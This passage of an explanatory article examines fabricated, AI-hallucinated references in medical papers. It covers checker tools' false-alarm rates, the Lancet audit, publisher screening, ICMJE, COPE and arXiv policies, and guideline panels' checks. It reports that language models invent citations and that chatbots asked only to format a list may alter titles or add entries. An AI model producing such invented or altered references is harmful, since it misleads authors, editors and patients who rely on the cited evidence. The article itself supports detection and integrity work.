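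That may be unfair to HalRef, because its developer built it for papers in the format of one computational linguistics conference. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so it would fail to find most medical papers. Of the five, only Hallucinator lists PubMed among its sources, although Crossref and OpenAlex contain most of the same journal articles.

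The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the percentages could be quite different on another set. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong authors, wrong DOIs and similar faults as problems, so the precision for fabricated references alone would be lower than the table shows. The recall could be higher or lower.

They trace many of the false flags to ordinary technical problems. Software often splits references incorrectly when it reads a PDF, databases have gaps, and some tools need extra components that are hard to set up.

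### One invented reference among 150

A precision of 47% sounds tolerable, but it depends on a third of the references being problematic. In most reviews the share is far smaller. If *p* is the share of references that are false, *r* the tool's recall and *f* the share of real references it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a journal receives a review with 150 references, one of which is the invented study of drug A. The journal runs a tool like RefChecker, which catches 97% of false references but wrongly flags about half of the real ones. The tool will almost certainly flag the invented study, but it will also flag about 75 of the 149 real references, so its precision falls from 47% to 1.3%.

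At three minutes per reference, an editor would spend nearly four hours checking the 76 flagged references, about half the seven and a half hours needed to check all 150 without a tool. But by the higher of the estimates for 2025, only one review in 40 contains a fabricated reference, so the editor would check about 3,000 flags for each affected review.

Some of those flags would mark real errors. According to CIDRAP, the Lancet audit cites earlier research showing that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. At that rate, a review with 150 references would have about 37 with errors such as a wrong year or a misspelt author, and a perfect tool for finding mismatches would flag all of them. An editor would have to separate these errors from fabrications.

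Other software flags far fewer references. GPTZero, a New York company, checked more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and sent about 9,000 for manual checking. That is 1.3%, or about two in a review with 150 references, which an editor could check in a few minutes. This suggests that flagging half of all real references is a weakness of the tools that do so, not of automated checking in general. However, the figure doesn't measure how many invented references the software missed, and medical references may be harder or easier to trace than those in computing.

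### How the Lancet audit avoided false alarms

Topaz and colleagues reached 91% precision by calling a reference fabricated only after it failed several checks in a row. They raised roughly 360 false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references they checked.

Three reviewers tested the result by independently judging 500 entries. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so the reviewers must have agreed more often than the seven in ten cases, approximately, that the letter reports. If they judged about 91% of the entries to be fabricated, they agreed on roughly 95%. Even so, people looking for the same title sometimes disagree about whether the work exists.

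The filters keep false alarms rare, but each can discard invented references along with real ones. If Zhao and colleagues' estimate is right, the audit caught only about one in twenty invented references, probably mostly because it skipped those without a PubMed ID. On the review with 150 references, its method would almost never flag a real one, but it would probably miss the invented study too.

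That is a sensible choice for a count of millions, where nobody could check a long list of doubtful cases. But a journal can tolerate a few false alarms per manuscript, because it can ask the author about them, and it shouldn't miss 19 out of 20 fabrications.

### Checks before peer review

Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers automatically check references before peer review and screen the papers they have already published. They also recommend that indexing services add integrity notes to papers' records and that research integrity databases give fabricated references their own category. By December 2026, publishers had made visible progress on checking new submissions but much less on the other recommendations.

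Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers has its own tool, which finds possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though its head of research integrity says not all of these are real. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that it was still exploring options for screening across its journals.

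Some editors check references with tools made for other purposes. Alison Johnston, the political economy editor who rejected a quarter of her January submissions, uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detector. A real reference usually appears in other papers' bibliographies in nearly the same words, so a reference with an odd or partial match is worth looking up.

These checks let some invented references through. Nature's sample included about 800 publications from each of the five large publishers, and at least six from each had untraceable references. All of those publications date from 2025, and some may predate their publisher's current checks.

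Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of The Lancet, told Lin in July 2026 that the journal automatically screens new submissions for duplicated content and for references that no database can confirm. Editors run further checks later and look up any reference that seems doubtful. If they find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if they had initially accepted it. Where the problem is common, they may also contact the authors' institution and suggest better training in using AI.

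Kleinert said that current tools can't always detect a realistic invented reference. She called on publishers to work together to improve detection and to agree on what to do when they find an invented reference.

Publishers don't yet agree on how to handle hallucinated references. Springer Nature told Nature that it withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may either reject the manuscript or ask for a revision, and Wiley may only ask the author to clarify if the problem is minor. Johnston doesn't let authors resubmit the work to her journal.

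### Rules for authors and editors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026, annotated edition). The general principles in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* make people responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped them produce and for citing appropriate sources, but don't tell journals to look up references. *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says authors should check their content before submitting it, and warns editors that some authors won't admit to using AI.

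They do restrict how a journal can go about it. Editors shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. This applies to an outside company's checker, but a journal could also run a tool on its own computers.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source, which would rule out citing a chatbot's answer as evidence. An author who learns of a real paper from a chatbot, reads it and cites it hasn't broken that rule. *ICMJE Updates 2025*, from Enago, a company that sells editing services, describes this earlier change more broadly, as a ban on AI-generated citations.

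RheumNow describes a stricter journal policy, under which authors may not use LLMs to generate or format references and should use reference management software instead. Banning AI formatting makes sense, because a chatbot asked only to format a list can change a title or add an entry. But an editor can't see how an author formatted a list, so the journal still has to check the references.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, issued new retraction guidelines in 2025. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that the guidelines call for retraction when a journal finds misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI. According to an article carried by the publishers' association ALPSP, the guidelines also name citation manipulation. That term usually refers to adding citations to raise someone's citation count, not to citing a paper that doesn't exist.

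Neither ground clearly covers an author who disclosed using AI but missed one invented reference. COPE held an online forum on citation integrity in June 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*. The Lancet belongs to COPE, and Kleinert was still asking for common principles in July.

The toughest published penalty comes from arXiv, the preprint server. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) quotes arXiv's announcement that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Some authors reacted with disbelief that they could be held accountable for their reference lists.

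The penalty might deter careless authors, but few medical reviews appear on arXiv, so it will have little direct effect on the papers that guideline panels read.

### Published papers, indexes and databases

Screening new submissions does not remove fabricated references from papers already in print. Even if newer models rarely invent references, as a late November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested ("Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past"), those already published will remain. Topaz said in May that the contamination his team found "does not go away when the AI gets better".

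No large publisher appears to have announced a systematic check of its whole back catalogue. The five publishers in Nature's sample said they would investigate the publications it had flagged. Volunteers find others. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, used his own software to find more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. A report doesn't guarantee that the journal will act, since publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit.

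The work of checking flagged references is a real obstacle. The 2.5 million papers in the audit contain 125.6 million references. A tool that wrongly flags half of the real ones would produce about 60 million flags, and one that flags 1.3%, as GPTZero's did, would still produce 1.6 million. The audit's filters left 4,046 flags, which people could check in a few weeks, but the filters would miss most of the invented references. Publishers could start with the reviews that guidelines cite, because there are few enough of them to check and a mistake in one is more likely to matter.

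Indexing services have done little to warn readers. Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, drafted new rules for its members in 2026. Under the draft, members may not sell references, and they are to respond promptly to concerns and mark retracted papers clearly. To prevent padding, they are also not to register references that aren't in the article's own list. The draft doesn't require that cited works exist, so a publisher that follows it will pass on an invented reference exactly as the author wrote it.

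Crossref (2026) consulted members on the draft from August to October and planned to publish the final version in December. In an April guide, Crossref (2026) and DataCite, another DOI registry, encourage publishers to supply good records of references and retractions, and readers to report inconsistencies. PubMed doesn't appear to have introduced a note for papers with fabricated references. A guideline author who finds an affected review there will see a warning only if the journal has published a correction or retraction.

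A separate category for fabricated references in integrity databases would take the fewest resources of the four remedies, but Retraction Watch, the best-known database, had not adopted one by September 2026. Its list of reasons for retraction puts fabricated references under "Concerns/Issues about Referencing/Attributions", together with problems such as citing other work that carries a warning. That definition dates from February 2025, before the audit, and the database's change log shows no separate category added since. Anyone counting papers retracted over fabricated references therefore has to read the retraction notices one by one.

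A new category would help less than it might seem, because the database is meant to include every retraction but not every correction, according to the same log. Journals that follow Topaz's advice would correct most affected papers and leave them in print, and many of those corrections would never enter the database.

### What guideline makers check

Guideline panels and systematic reviewers have integrity checks of their own, but these deal mainly with trials that exist and may be fraudulent.

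Cochrane's policy on potentially problematic studies applies when a study's data or findings are in serious doubt, even if no journal has retracted it. Review authors have to look for retractions and other published warnings about the studies they include. An international group of researchers developed INSPECT-SR, a tool for judging whether randomised trials can be trusted. For each trial, the reviewer looks for notices about the paper, considers how the trial was run and registered, examines the text and figures, and assesses whether the results are plausible.

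An invented trial would fail these checks immediately, but reviewers apply them only to the trials that supply their data, not to a study cited in the introduction to show how common kidney injury is.

In 2025, four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) backed the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Under their joint statement, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and should report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

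In principle, this responsibility covers an invented reference in a background paragraph, but neither Cochrane's policy nor INSPECT-SR nor the AI guidance appears to require anyone to look up the references there. This is consistent with how Cochrane handles retracted studies in background text, which it expects to be removed at the next update.

Cochrane's Ella Flemyng told Retraction Watch that the growth of AI makes it more important than ever to do full systematic reviews that meet the expected standards. Such reviews would protect the evidence behind a recommendation, but a panel could still introduce fabricated citations into the explanatory text around it by copying sentences from elsewhere.

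A guideline panel could close much of this gap by looking up references by hand. Checking 500 references at three minutes each takes 25 hours, which is little for a project that lasts years and affects many patients. These lookups would also reveal retracted papers. A panel with less time could start with references cited for specific figures, such as the finding that one in ten patients had kidney injury after starting drug A.

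Where the panel took a claim from a review, somebody also has to look up the study that the review cites for it.

### False accusations and real papers

A flag from a reference-checking tool does not prove that a citation is fabricated. If journals rejected every manuscript in which a tool like RefChecker flagged something, they would turn away almost every honest author. Nature's check used better software, but 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications still had genuine references, often in a style that the program failed to recognise.

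The Lancet letter's web page gives Google Scholar links for its references, and a reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article found that two of the ten returned no results. The cited works presumably exist, but a careless checker could have mistaken the audit's own references for fabrications.

Some of the cases that Nature's journalists couldn't settle involved regional journals in languages other than English. Researchers who cite local studies are probably more likely to be falsely accused of inventing a source, and they may be citing the only evidence on patients in their country. A journal can reduce the harm by asking for a copy of the cited paper before it decides anything, since an author who has read the paper can usually produce one.

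Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors could show how an error had been introduced, for example by a translation tool, and that the rest of the paper was reliable. More often, he said, hallucinated references reflect wider problems with the content.

The most serious limit is that a reference can pass every check and still not support the sentence that cites it. If each of the 150 references in the review is cited for one statement, Baethge and Jergas's estimate of 8% implies about 12 serious misquotations. A perfect search for invented works would find the one invented reference but miss all 12 misquotations. Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able even to detect AI-generated citations that refer to real papers but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete.

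Checks before peer review could even increase the number of real papers cited for claims they don't support. Suppose an author cites a study for the claim that drug A causes kidney injury in one patient in ten, and the journal finds that the study doesn't exist. The author can ask a chatbot with search for a real paper on kidney injury and cite that instead. The new reference will pass the check whether or not the paper includes the one-in-ten figure. Journals that allow a revision could ask the author to point to the passage that supports the claim. A guideline panel can open the paper and look for the number before repeating it, which would catch both invented studies and misquoted ones.
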